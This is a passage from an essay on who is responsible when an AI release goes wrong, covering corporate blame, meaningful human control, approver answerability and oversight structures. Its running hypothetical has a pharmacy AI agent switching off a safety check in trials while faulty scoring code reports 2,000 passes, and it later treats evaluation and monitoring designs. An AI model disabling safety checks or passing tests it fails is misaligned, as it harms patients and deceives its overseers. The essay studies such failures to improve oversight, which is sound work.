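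Approvers rarely act alone, but adding a second person may not reduce the errors people make when they rely on a machine. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people who monitored a simulated flight alone with crews of two. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid had failed to report, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. In a related experiment, participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

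These were small crews doing a simple task. A committee that argues for a week may do better, or it may do worse if each member assumes that another has looked at the data. A company can test its own approval chain by planting a fault in the evidence for a mock release, as the researchers did with the physicians' recommendations, and seeing whether anyone finds it before the approver signs.

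## Whether the organisation itself can be blamed

A company decides how much time its engineers get, what its reviewers look at, and whether anyone tests the approval chain before relying on it. When a release goes wrong, people often blame the company, and they don't always mean its managers. Thompson accepted that people may condemn an organisation, provided they keep looking for the individuals at fault. A further question is whether a company can deserve blame in its own right.

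### Pettit's argument

In *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit argued that it can. A group agent is an organisation able to form judgements and act on them as a unit. Pettit thinks people can properly hold any agent responsible for a choice, whether the agent is a person or a group, if it meets three conditions:

1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
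2. It can judge the options, and has access to the evidence it needs to do so.
3. It has enough control to choose between the options on the basis of that judgement.

An agent that meets all three is not necessarily blameworthy, because it may have chosen well or have a good excuse.

Pettit's main example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge, and the company's standing orders required captains to assume the ship was ready unless someone reported a problem. (The scoring code in the pharmacy case treated missing recordings similarly.) An official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed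 because they could not show that any sufficiently senior individual was guilty.

Pettit warns that if people can blame only individuals, the members of an organisation could arrange their work so that each has a good excuse, and then do harm for which nobody has to answer.

This danger doesn't prove that companies can be blameworthy. Christian List, who wrote a book on group agency with Pettit, warns in *Group Responsibility* (2019) against inferring that a group is responsible just because a harm would otherwise have no culprit. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre in which nobody acted wrongly. The crowd is not to blame, even though the injured might want someone to blame.

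List thinks a company differs from a crowd because it is an agent, meaning that it has goals and a view of how things are, and acts on both. Economists explain what firms do in these terms, and List argues that if the best explanations must treat firms as agents, we have a provisional reason to believe they are. This standard is easy to meet, since he allows that even a thermostat can be interpreted as an agent of this kind, whereas Pettit's conditions are stricter.

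### The conditions applied to a release

The company in the running example easily meets the first condition. It could release the pharmacy agent, delay it or test it further, and patients' lives depended on the choice.

The organisation also seems to meet the second condition. It had a procedure for judging whether the agent was safe, and it treated the approver's signature as its own verdict. It also had the evidence in its files, both the 1,942 recordings and the sheet showing 2,000 passes, although no employee had compared the two.

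It would be unfair, though, to say that a company knows everything in its files. A large company has millions of documents, and some facts would emerge only if somebody happened to compare two of them. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of what a company knows when AI systems mediate its decisions, which could help a court decide what the company could have found out. For moral blame, it seems fairer to ask what the approver would have learned from a reasonable procedure, which in this case would have included counting the recordings.

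Ignorance is a worse excuse for the company than for its staff. Suppose an engineer on a short deadline has a 1% chance of accepting seriously faulty scoring code for a test. She can sincerely believe that it won't happen to her. But a company that runs 200 such tests a year should expect about two serious faults, and has an 87% chance of at least one. The engineer can also blame the deadline, but the company set it. The approver may not have known that an AI tool wrote the code, but the company supplied the tool.

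The third condition is the most disputed, because a company acts only through its members, and so the members may seem to have all the control. Pettit answers with the example of water boiling in a sealed flask until the glass breaks. A particular molecule starts the crack, but the boiling made it nearly certain that some molecule would, and in that sense the boiling controlled the result. Likewise, the company's deadlines and narrow reviews made it likely that somebody would eventually approve a release based on a false score sheet, and the engineer happened to be the one who accepted the faulty code.

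Comparing the engineer to a molecule that cracks the glass doesn't excuse her, because unlike the molecule, she could have refused to accept the code. The comparison does support the claim that the company had a kind of control she lacked, because changing the procedure would have reduced the risk in every test, while her refusal would have affected only one.

### When AI tools do much of the judging

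A company that hands its testing and reviewing to AI tools may still judge its options, as Pettit's second condition requires. One reason to think so comes from List (2021), who in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* regards a group agent as a kind of AI system whose hardware is social instead of electronic. People in different roles take in information, combine it under rules and produce a decision that may differ from what any of them thinks. If a company can judge through committees, it can probably judge partly through software too.

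The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis warned on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that companies could escape most liability by automating, because the law identifies a company's misconduct with that of its employees. Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* proposes counting algorithms integral to a company's thinking as part of its mind, much as some philosophers count a calculator as part of its user's mind. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) suggests treating an algorithm like an employee if the company substantially controls it and benefits from it.

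Whether the tool is part of the company's mind may not matter much for moral blame. If it is, the company made the scoring mistake itself, and otherwise it relied on an outside source, but in both cases the company is to blame only if it should have caught the mistake.

It matters more whether the company can still respond to reasons. Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* bases corporate responsibility on the claim that companies are "conversable", meaning roughly that others can reason with them and challenge what they do. List considers the worry that a company has this ability only because its human members do. He replies that the test is how the whole organisation responds, whatever produces the response.

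That reply is fair in principle, but in practice the company's ability to judge may depend mostly on its people. Suppose a hospital pharmacist had written to the company before the release to ask whether anyone had watched the trials. If the letter could have reached somebody with the power to delay the release, the company was still able to reconsider. If an AI tool would have answered by quoting the score sheet, and nobody would have read the exchange, the company had lost much of its ability to judge this release. It would still have been responsible for its earlier decision to adopt such a procedure.

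In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox expects that people and AI agents may soon routinely work together in groups, and asks who should be held responsible when such a group acts badly. List is open to some AI systems becoming responsible themselves if they could make moral judgements and be guided by them, although in 2021 he thought no existing system qualified. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that even a robot with all the capacities of a moral agent would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because of its history. A similar argument seems weaker for companies because, although founders give a company its purposes, its members can usually revise them. The company in the running example could certainly have revised its test procedure.

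List would let regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take on that responsibility. He wants to stop people from escaping the consequences of a decision by saying "the algorithm did it". A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, and that a transfer of liability plausibly fills a gap only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. The second objection seems right about blame, because a contract that settles who pays for the three deaths can't make anyone deserve blame for them.

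### Objections to blaming a company

Sparrow held that only something that can suffer can be punished. On this view, a company can no more be punished than the autonomous aircraft in his example. List accepts that companies have no conscious experience, and partly for this reason he denies that they matter morally for their own sake. But he thinks responsibility requires judgement and control, not feelings. He adds that a society can fine a company or restrict its permission to operate, much as it can take away a person's liberty.

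A company may treat a fine as a business cost. Pettit replies that a person can do the same, and that society must make clear that the fine expresses condemnation. This is a good reply about punishment, but it leaves out the remorse that many people want from a wrongdoer. Still, a company can do more than the pharmacy agent, which others would have to retrain. It can admit a fault, compensate the victims with its own money and change how it tests the next product.

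Another worry is that blaming the company lets individuals escape blame. Pettit says that the company is to blame for making the harm likely and the individuals for what they did to bring it about, so blaming one doesn't reduce the blame due to the other. The logic is sound, but in practice journalists and prosecutors have limited time, and a company may willingly pay a large settlement to end the questions. That risk is a reason to investigate individuals as well, but it doesn't show that the company is innocent.

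Companies also change in ways that people can't. The ferry's owner dropped the name Townsend Thoresen within months of the disaster, and prosecutors later charged the company under its new name. They were right that it was the same company, just as a country still owes its debts after an election. The company is still to blame for the deaths even if new leaders have replaced the old procedures, but there is then less reason to restrict what it does now. A dissolved company, like a dead person, can't be punished, but owners can dissolve a company on purpose and move its staff and products to another one. People would then have good reason to make their demands of the successor, particularly if it kept the same procedures.

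A company too disorganised to judge its options fails Pettit's second condition, so it seems to escape blame because it is so badly run. List answers that society should never have allowed such a company to run ferries. Pettit thinks it can make sense to hold an organisation responsible before it is fully fit to be held responsible, as parents do with children, because this encourages it to become fit. This may justify the practice, but it doesn't show that the company deserved the blame. A better answer is that most such companies were once able to see that their procedures were poor, and neglected them. Their ignorance is then culpable, like that of a doctor who failed to read the journals.

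Braham and van Hees doubt that individual responsibility falls short as easily as Pettit suggests. They consider herders who ruin a shared pasture because each grazes the most profitable number of cattle. No herder could have saved the pasture alone, but all of them are responsible if each could reasonably have kept a herd small enough not to add to the damage.

Frank Hindriks argues that people can be at fault for mistaken beliefs even when they vote sincerely. Of the three reviewers who each doubted a different claim in a safety case, two accepted that the scoring was correct. If it was wrong and those two should have found this out, then by his argument they are to blame for their votes, and the company is not the only one at fault.

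The pharmacy case supports Braham and van Hees up to a point, because the engineer and probably some others were at fault. The company also had a fault of its own, a procedure that was bound to let some unchecked tests through. If one manager designed that procedure and knew its weakness, blaming the company adds little to blaming the manager. But procedures often result from many reasonable decisions by people who have since left. The company may then be the only agent that was there throughout and could have fixed the procedure.

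### What members owe

Pettit thinks that when a group is responsible, all its members share that responsibility equally, in addition to any blame for their own acts. He considers this fair because members have at least some influence over the group, unlike people it merely hires. He suggests that even the ferry's deckhands might have been expected to warn managers or raise safety at a union meeting.

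Equal shares may be a reasonable way to divide a cost, such as a lost bonus, but they are a poor way to divide blame. A payroll clerk at the pharmacy company did nothing wrong and would not have known there was anything to object to. List quotes the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued in 1970 that if an organised group is responsible for failing to do something, it doesn't follow that any particular member is.

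Members' duties are a better guide. List says that people can be responsible for a group's act if they knowingly and willingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it. In the pharmacy company, whoever decided that the reviewers would compare the report with the score sheet had a duty to ask what that comparison could miss. Managers and directors had a duty to supervise the procedure, including finding out how often engineers accept code they haven't understood. Anyone who neglected one of these duties is to blame for that neglect, even if they had never heard of this test.

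Employees with less power have a duty to object when they see a serious danger. How much they must do depends on what they know and what they would risk by objecting. A colleague who knew that the engineer hadn't finished checking the code should at least have told the manager. If the company had a habit of punishing people who raised concerns, the colleague would have a better excuse for silence, and those who created or tolerated the habit would be more to blame.

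Members of an organisation can have duties even if they did nothing wrong. After the deaths, staff who had no part in the release may have to preserve the recordings, answer the families' questions or suspend other products that went through the same tests. Anyone who destroyed the recordings to protect the company would be to blame for a separate wrong.

### Blaming the company for the three deaths

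If people blamed the pharmacy company, they would be criticising the deadline, the narrow reviews and the unchecked use of the tool together, which explains what went wrong more accurately than blaming one careless engineer. The families could confront an organisation that holds the evidence and can pay compensation, even if the engineer and the approver have left. The company would also have a reason to repair the procedure for all its tests, whereas dismissing the engineer would leave her replacement with the same tool and the same two-day deadline.

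But a verdict against the company would not establish who knew about the unfinished check, who could have stopped the release, or who has to count the recordings before the next release. It would not satisfy relatives who want a person to feel guilty or go to prison. It would also harm employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong, and perhaps patients, if the company withdrew other products that worked well.

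## What meaningful human control requires of an approval

Even if the company is to blame, who has to count the recordings before its next release depends on how it designs its approval chain. An influential standard for such designs came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments and scholars had agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had worked out in detail what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defined it in a way that designers could use as a requirement. The definition was meant to cover self-driving cars and medical robots as well as weapons, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later extended it to their four responsibility gaps.

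The definition starts from the observation that a person in the loop may control very little. Someone whose only task is to push a button when a light comes on affects the system but lacks the information and options to control it. An approver who signs whenever the score sheet shows no problems is in a worryingly similar position.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of free will by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while someone outside needs help fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply similar requirements to whole systems of people and machines.

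The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Good results are not enough to show that it does. In one example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To know whether a system tracks something, one has to know what it would have done if that thing had been different.

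The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, two things. The first is what the system can do and what effects it may have. The second is that other people may legitimately hold those effects against that person. The same person has to meet both parts of the condition. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders know they will answer for it but overestimate the weapon. In that case, nobody meets the condition.

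A person can meet the condition by preparing in advance. A pilot can't inspect a collision-avoidance system in the seconds before a collision, but is supposed to check before the flight, personally or through others, that the cockpit will allow the right response. A pilot who skipped this check may be responsible for the collision. If the pilot checked properly but an inspector was careless, responsibility traces back to the inspector. Designers have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult.

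### Testing the pharmacy approval

In an approval chain, tracking requires that the decision would have been different if the evidence had been bad, and that a serious doubt can stop a release.

"Bad evidence" can mean a bad result or a bad test. If the score sheet had shown 58 violations, the pharmacy chain's approver would probably have refused to sign. But the company could not respond to a bad test, because the sheet would have shown 2,000 passes however often the agent switched off the safety check. The company's decision depended on a clean sheet, just as the program's answer depended on snow.

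The chain also does poorly on the second question. The review team raised one substantial doubt, about whether the simulated pharmacy was realistic, and got some of the wording changed. Nobody ran another trial to find out whether the doubt deserved more than that. The engineer also had a doubt, but she had only two days left. A more forceful objection might have delayed the release, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, and nobody at the company had evidence that this one was.

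Under the tracing condition, the engineer resembles the programmers and the approver resembles the commanders. The engineer knew that she didn't understand part of the tool's code, but probably didn't expect to answer for the release. The approver expected to answer for it, but may not have known that a tool had written the code. A lenient judge could still find that the chain meets the condition, because the approver was "in a position to understand" and only had to ask. A company should want more. Before the decision, it could have the approver describe the most likely ways for the evidence to be wrong, and postpone the decision if the approver can't.

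The tool's work also failed to track the right reason. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) adopt a distinction between reasons close to an action and more distant ones, such as plans and values. They imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal makes sense, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. The secretary has followed the immediate reasons and missed the group leader's commitment to teaching. In the pharmacy case, the tool likewise completed its immediate task of producing scores but did not serve their purpose, which was to find out whether patients would be safe.

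Because nobody can supervise every small step such an agent takes, Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to specify in advance its purposes, its limits, the values it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back. That person then inspects what the agent did and revises these terms. For the scoring tool, a rule that a trial without a complete recording is not a pass would have been enough. Such a rule is much harder to think of before the first failure than after it, so most of the benefit would have to come from the inspections.

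### A repaired approval chain

Suppose the company makes three changes before it tests the pharmacy agent.

First, a colleague from outside the test team plants faults in copies of the test code. The engineer and the reviewers then handle these copies as if they were real. In one copy, an added line stops the program from saving the recording of every 20th trial. The score sheet still shows 2,000 passes, the team reports them, and the reviewers confirm the figures. The colleague then reveals that 100 of the recordings were never saved.

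This shows the company what its checks can't detect. Normally the company can't observe whether the decision would have changed, but planting a fault lets it test this. It can then correct the rule for missing recordings before the real trials begin. But the exercise reveals only the kinds of fault that someone thinks to plant. If the colleague had planted only arithmetic errors, the reviewers might have caught them all, and the real fault would have remained.

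The second change is to have other people build another scoring tool that works from different data. This tool uses the simulated pharmacy's own log, which shows when the safety check was on, instead of the recordings. It lists 58 violations where the first tool found none. In the original chain, every favourable document depended on one score sheet, and the second tool removes that dependence.

Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that independence has to be measured for each pair of tools, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public code. Hiring another team or buying from another vendor would therefore not have guaranteed it. He proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the first tool's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 means that the two tools fail independently. Suppose the first tool makes a serious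 scoring error in 2% of tests, and the checker misses 10% of planted errors. The checker will then miss a serious error by the first tool in one test out of 500 if the ratio is 1, and in one out of 125 if it is 4.

Ghanem also cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which coding agents wrote 48 programs to the same specification. The programs often failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so variety helped, but the programs were still not independent. If the instructions in the pharmacy case had not said what a missing recording meant, two tools that both read recordings might well have interpreted it the same way. A ten-line program that counts files would have been a better second check than another language model, because it shares none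 of the first model's tendencies.

The third change is to allow more time. With two days left, the team might have dismissed the 58 disagreements as a bug in the new tool, since the old one gave the result everybody expected. In the repaired chain, the release can't go ahead until someone has explained every disagreement. The engineer reruns the 58 trials with a separate recorder, which takes her less than ten hours at ten minutes each, and watches the agent switch off the check. This removes the failure on the second tracking question, because a doubt can now delay a release. Extra time alone would have achieved little, because the reviewers could have spent two more weeks comparing the report with the score sheet.

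Ghanem adds the condition that human reviewers, who often fail to catch a machine's errors, should record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In the pharmacy chain, a reviewer who first had to write down what would make 2,000 passes believable might have thought of the recordings. Starting with the AI tool's favourable opinion gave a reviewer less reason to think of them.

With these changes the chain tracks this kind of danger, but it may still fail the tracing condition. The approver could receive a summary stating that the team had resolved all discrepancies, and sign it without knowing that a tool wrote the code. The company therefore also has to give the approver the results of the planted-fault exercise, including the faults that people missed, and make clear who will answer for relying on the tool. (A signature may or may not achieve the second of these.)

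### Whether one person can understand enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that military commanders currently meet the tracing condition. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, its resistance to tampering, and whether staff could switch it off at once. The approver of a general-purpose AI model faces a longer list, covering biology, computer security and the model's tendencies, and perhaps nobody understands enough to approve such a release.

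Meaningful human control requires an approver to understand what a system can do, but not necessarily how it works inside. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) makes a similar point about research. Biologists can't turn a large machine-learning model of cancer into an account of the mechanism that causes the disease. But if they only want the model to sort tumours into types, they can check its answers against clinical and laboratory measurements. An opaque tool can thus be under control for one purpose but not for another. Likewise, an approver doesn't need to know why a model writes faulty code, but does need to know which faults are likely and how staff looked for them.

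That answer is enough for a pharmacy agent, which one competent person could understand in this sense, but it is less convincing for the largest releases. For those, a company could divide the condition, so that for each way the evidence might fail, one person understands that failure and knows that they will answer for it. This is weaker than the original condition, because a danger that arises from two faults together might be nobody's responsibility. Baum and colleagues are stricter about AI agents in high-risk uses. They hold that if nobody can oversee a system properly, its deployment should wait.

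### Explanations written by AI tools

A company might try to fill the gap in the approver's understanding by having the AI tool explain its work. In the pharmacy case, the tool might have written that the code examines each recording and marks the trial as a pass if it finds no violation. Even if this explanation were accurate, the approver would feel that they understood the scoring without having learned the one fact that mattered.

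More explanation is not necessarily better. Baum and colleagues point out that a system that produces a million justifications nobody can read is not open to inspection, even if each one is correct. Explaining each of the 2,000 passes separately would have hidden what 58 of them had in common. A plain list of the trials, sorted by recording length, would have put those 58 at the top.

An approver should also want the tool to summarize the raw record of the engineer's work. A summary of the finished safety report will probably leave out abandoned attempts and unanswered questions, which are often the best clues to where the evidence is weak. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), a proposal for disclosing how researchers use AI in ethics, applies the tracing condition to scholarship and includes a similar requirement. Its documentation is so extensive that AI models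 have to write the summaries, and they must work from the raw record of each session so that the summaries don't make the work look more coherent than it was.

An explanation helps with tracing if it lets a person predict what the tool's work will do in a case they have chosen. The approver, or someone working for them, could pick an awkward case such as a missing recording, predict the score from the explanation, and then run the code. If the prediction is wrong or the explanation doesn't yield one, the approver has gained confidence without understanding. A company should therefore not rely on approvers' own reports that an explanation was clear. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, combines questionnaires about drivers' sense of control with measurements of their behaviour. A company could similarly compare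 approvers' confidence with how many planted faults they find.

### How much control is enough

Both conditions come in degrees. Ratti treats control as a continuum, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A company could exploit this by declaring that whatever control it has is enough.

Some chains fail on any plausible threshold. The original pharmacy chain could not detect a violation that cut off its own recording. For less obvious cases, a company can derive a threshold from the risk it is prepared to defend. Suppose 2% of the systems it builds are unsafe, it approves all the safe ones, and it wants no more than one in 1,000 approved systems to be unsafe. Its chain must then stop about 95% of the unsafe systems. For the company to be 95% confident of this, the chain would have to catch about 60 planted faults in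 a row, and the faults would have to resemble real ones. Few companies could honestly claim to have done that test. With the limit stated as a number, people can debate whether one in 1,000 is acceptable.

A harder problem is whose reasons the chain should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what the commander wants. By the same logic, a company that knowingly released a dangerous agent to beat a competitor would be in control of its decision. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that tracking is not a neutral standard. An approval test therefore has to specify that patient safety is among the reasons that count, and how much it counts. The philosopher Kozlovski finds that the framework's supporters have given little thought to what may happen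 when reasons are weighed against each other. If the pharmacy agent would also prevent many ordinary dispensing errors, stopping its release because of a doubt would leave patients exposed to those errors.

### Control without blame, and control gaps

A company can pass both tests and still release a system that kills people. Suppose the repaired chain approves a corrected agent, which later fails in a way no simulation had reproduced. The approver had control but doesn't deserve blame, because they understood the evidence, knew they would answer for the decision, and took proper care.

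This is an objection to meaningful human control only if its purpose is to make sure that someone is always blameworthy. Baum and colleagues think it should secure what they call strict moral answerability, which holds regardless of fault. Their reason is that an unforeseeable harm leaves no chance to prevent it at the time, but the person in charge did have an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. The approver could not have foreseen this failure but could guard against overdoses, and so owes the families an account of how they did it. (Baum and colleagues limit their theory to one person supervising AI agents, so applying it to a whole approval chain is an extension.)

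Someone can also be to blame without having this kind of control. Nobody in the original chain met the tracing condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that such cases arguably involve a responsibility gap. But the engineer was still to blame for accepting code she knew she didn't understand.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) conclude in *The risks of autonomous machines* that the search for responsibility gaps is a mistake. They argue that when a machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is that some machines pose more risk than is morally acceptable, and they call this a control gap.

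Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) develop the argument in a second paper, *Artificial agents*. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed. They argue that this is incoherent because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. Critics could deny that there is always a reason to assign fitting blame. For example, thanks seem fitting for a rescuer who left without giving a name, even though nobody can deliver them. The argument also applies only to gaps defined as a shortfall in responsibility, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge that there are other useful ways to define them.

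Their positive proposal is more useful for approvals because it lets people look for a gap before anyone is harmed. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. A drunk driver has one from the moment he starts the car, whether or not he hits anybody. The pharmacy agent had one in every hospital that bought it, for two months before anyone died. They also apply the idea to organisations, so one can say that the company's approval procedure had a control gap too, which put all the company's products in doubt.

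But the concept doesn't settle the question of responsibility. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that if an artificial agent has a control gap, the people who built or regulated it must have failed in a duty. That seems too quick, because those people may have tested the agent with great care and received misleading results through no fault of their own. The agent would then pose an unacceptable risk even though no one was negligent, which is the case that originally worried believers in responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also hold that when bad management causes a control gap in an organisation, the staff whose work it obstructs are excused. This is too generous to the engineer, who could have reported her unfinished check despite the deadline.

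Looking for control gaps widens the choice of remedies. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four: turning the machine into a moral agent, giving people meaningful control over it, surrounding it with safety barriers, and restricting where it may operate. Nobody knows how to do the first for a pharmacy agent, and the repaired approval chain is an example of the second. A safety barrier might have been the simplest remedy. If the hospital's software had not allowed the agent to switch off a dose limit, the three patients would have lived, even though the score sheet was false and the approver didn't know it. Someone would still have had to test that barrier, but an approver can understand a test of one permission far more easily than 2,000 trials of an agent's behaviour.

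## Making a named person answerable for an approval

Even if the hospital's software had stopped the agent from switching off dose limits, someone at the pharmacy company would still have had to sign the release. After a death, the families can question whoever signed, but that person isn't obviously to blame, because signing a form doesn't change who was careless.

### What a signature can create

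In a 2015 article on autonomous weapons, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed closing the responsibility gap by having a senior commander agree, as a condition of the post, to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons later did. She would be answerable even if nothing but this agreement linked her to what happened. Champagne and Tonkens compared her to a patient who consents to the known risks of an operation.

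Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, argues that nobody can become blameworthy just by agreeing to accept blame. Blame is a response to a fault. If the commander took proper care, agreeing to accept blame can't make her deserve it, just as nobody becomes worthy of hatred by announcing that they are. If she was careless, she deserves blame whatever she agreed to. Strict criminal liability doesn't solve the problem either, because it normally covers minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike a massacre. Letting the commander decide each time whether to accept liability would be fairer to her, but she could then decline and leave the responsibility gap open.

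Kiener thinks people can take on answerability at will. In his view, the duty to explain may bring further duties to apologise, to find out how the injured are doing, and to prevent a repetition. He models taking on answerability on making a promise. The philosopher David Owens holds that promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them, and Kiener thinks people hurt by a machine have a similar interest. They want an explanation, but they also want someone to owe it to them, so that they can insist on it or waive it and their injury isn't treated as just a misfortune for an insurance company to handle.

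Only someone who helped to develop or use the system can do this for them, and the offer is worth more the closer that person was to the harm and the more their contribution mattered. In the pharmacy case these two measures conflict. The pharmacist on duty was closest to the deaths but contributed little, while the approver contributed a great deal, from another organisation and two months earlier. The approver's offer would probably be worth more to the families, because only the approver can explain why the company released the agent.

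Kiener admits that people may not volunteer. He suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs, which he thinks is fair because having to explain oneself is a much lighter burden than punishment. Baum and colleagues later applied this strict answerability to people who oversee AI agents, and it suits approvers well.

Naming a person who must answer for an approval can be useful even if approvers are already answerable because the decision is theirs. Kiener answers a similar objection by saying that a promise to help a friend is useful even when one already ought to help, because it makes a vague duty definite. Naming a person also gives the victims someone particular to address. This matters even if there is no responsibility gap. In a later paper, *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility instead. When many people are responsible, each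 can send the victims' families to someone else.

Goetze (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *Mind the Gap* without requiring anyone to volunteer. In Goetze's example, a child at a family dinner pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it and may not be to blame, but they should apologise and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a diner at the next table might, they would have failed to understand what being a parent involves. Goetze calls their position moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's begins. Developers are in this position because they choose a system's training data and rewards and decide when the training is finished.

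The strength of the duty depends on how central the connection is to a person's identity, so parents owe more for their children than citizens owe for their country. This works less well for approvers, because one who cares deeply about the job would seem to owe the families more than an indifferent colleague would. A duty attached to the post avoids this problem because it is the same for both.

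Neither theory makes a blameless person deserve blame. In an earlier article, *Moral entanglement*, Goetze (2021) distinguishes accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. A person can assume obligations by signing an approval, but the signature can't create a fault, and it doesn't help the families until somebody fulfils those obligations.

It can lead to blame indirectly, though. People can't make themselves late by declaring that they are, but they can accept an appointment and then miss it. Similarly, an approver can be blamed for failing to do what the form commits them to, so its wording matters a great deal. "I approve this release" commits the approver to almost nothing they could fail to do. "Someone outside the test team has counted the recordings, and I have seen the count" would have been false in the pharmacy case. An approver who signed it would have been lying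 or careless, and could no longer claim to have had no reason to look.

### Who looks after the procedure

Having a named person sign the release doesn't make the people who designed the approval chain answerable. They may have left years ago. Some of those who remain will have noticed weaknesses in the chain that they had no power to fix, while others who could have fixed them will not have noticed.

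In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson therefore recommends making people responsible for preventing future failures. After a failure, investigators should separate individuals' mistakes from defects in the structure. The organisation should then appoint particular people to monitor the structure and get it changed. If they neglect this, it will be clear whom to blame for the next disaster, even if a hundred people contributed to it. Thompson thinks this requires new posts, not just an extra line in existing managers' job descriptions.

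He wants these overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, so that they cannot excuse themselves by saying they were forced or did not know. The two requirements conflict, because people learn how an organisation really works by spending years in it and making friends there, which makes them less independent.

Thompson's examples show how the posts might work. Before the 2010 explosion that killed 11 workers on an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, one American agency was responsible for both promoting offshore drilling and making it safe. The government later split the agency up. Thompson would add a citizens' advisory council, like one set up in Alaska after the Exxon Valdez spill, because experts who regulate an industry tend to share its outlook.

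The rating agencies that approved worthless mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis had a different conflict of interest, because the banks selling the securities chose and paid them. This work brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. The US Senate voted for an independent board that would assign an agency to each new security based on the agency's past performance. The bank would still have paid but could not have chosen the agency. Congress dropped the proposal from the final law, but Thompson admires its design. The board would have been responsible for choosing good raters rather than redoing their ratings, so it would not have needed another board to redo its own work.

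At the pharmacy company, Thompson would presumably take control of testing away from anyone whose job is to get the agent sold. He would also make a named director with no stake in the product responsible for the approval procedure itself. The rating-agency proposal applies almost unchanged to outside evaluators, with the developer paying the evaluator and someone else choosing it. Anthropic has partly adopted this arrangement. It selects the external reviewers of its Risk Reports, but in an April update it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the selection (Anthropic, 2026).

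Responsibility for a procedure is easy to lose when a company divides its safety work by subject. In August, Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) described a report that senior staff in separate teams at OpenAI were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Dividing the work by subject puts an expert in charge of each danger, but it could easily leave no team responsible for a bug in test code that several of them share.

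### Executives who certify accounts

American executives already sign for evidence that they did not produce and could not fully check. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose chief executives denied knowing about them, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief of a listed company must each certify its quarterly and annual reports. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and its accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, and state that they have evaluated these controls and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers.

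The statements about controls are the part most worth copying, because a chief executive who can't personally add up a multinational's accounts can still find out whether anyone reconciles them with the bank statements.

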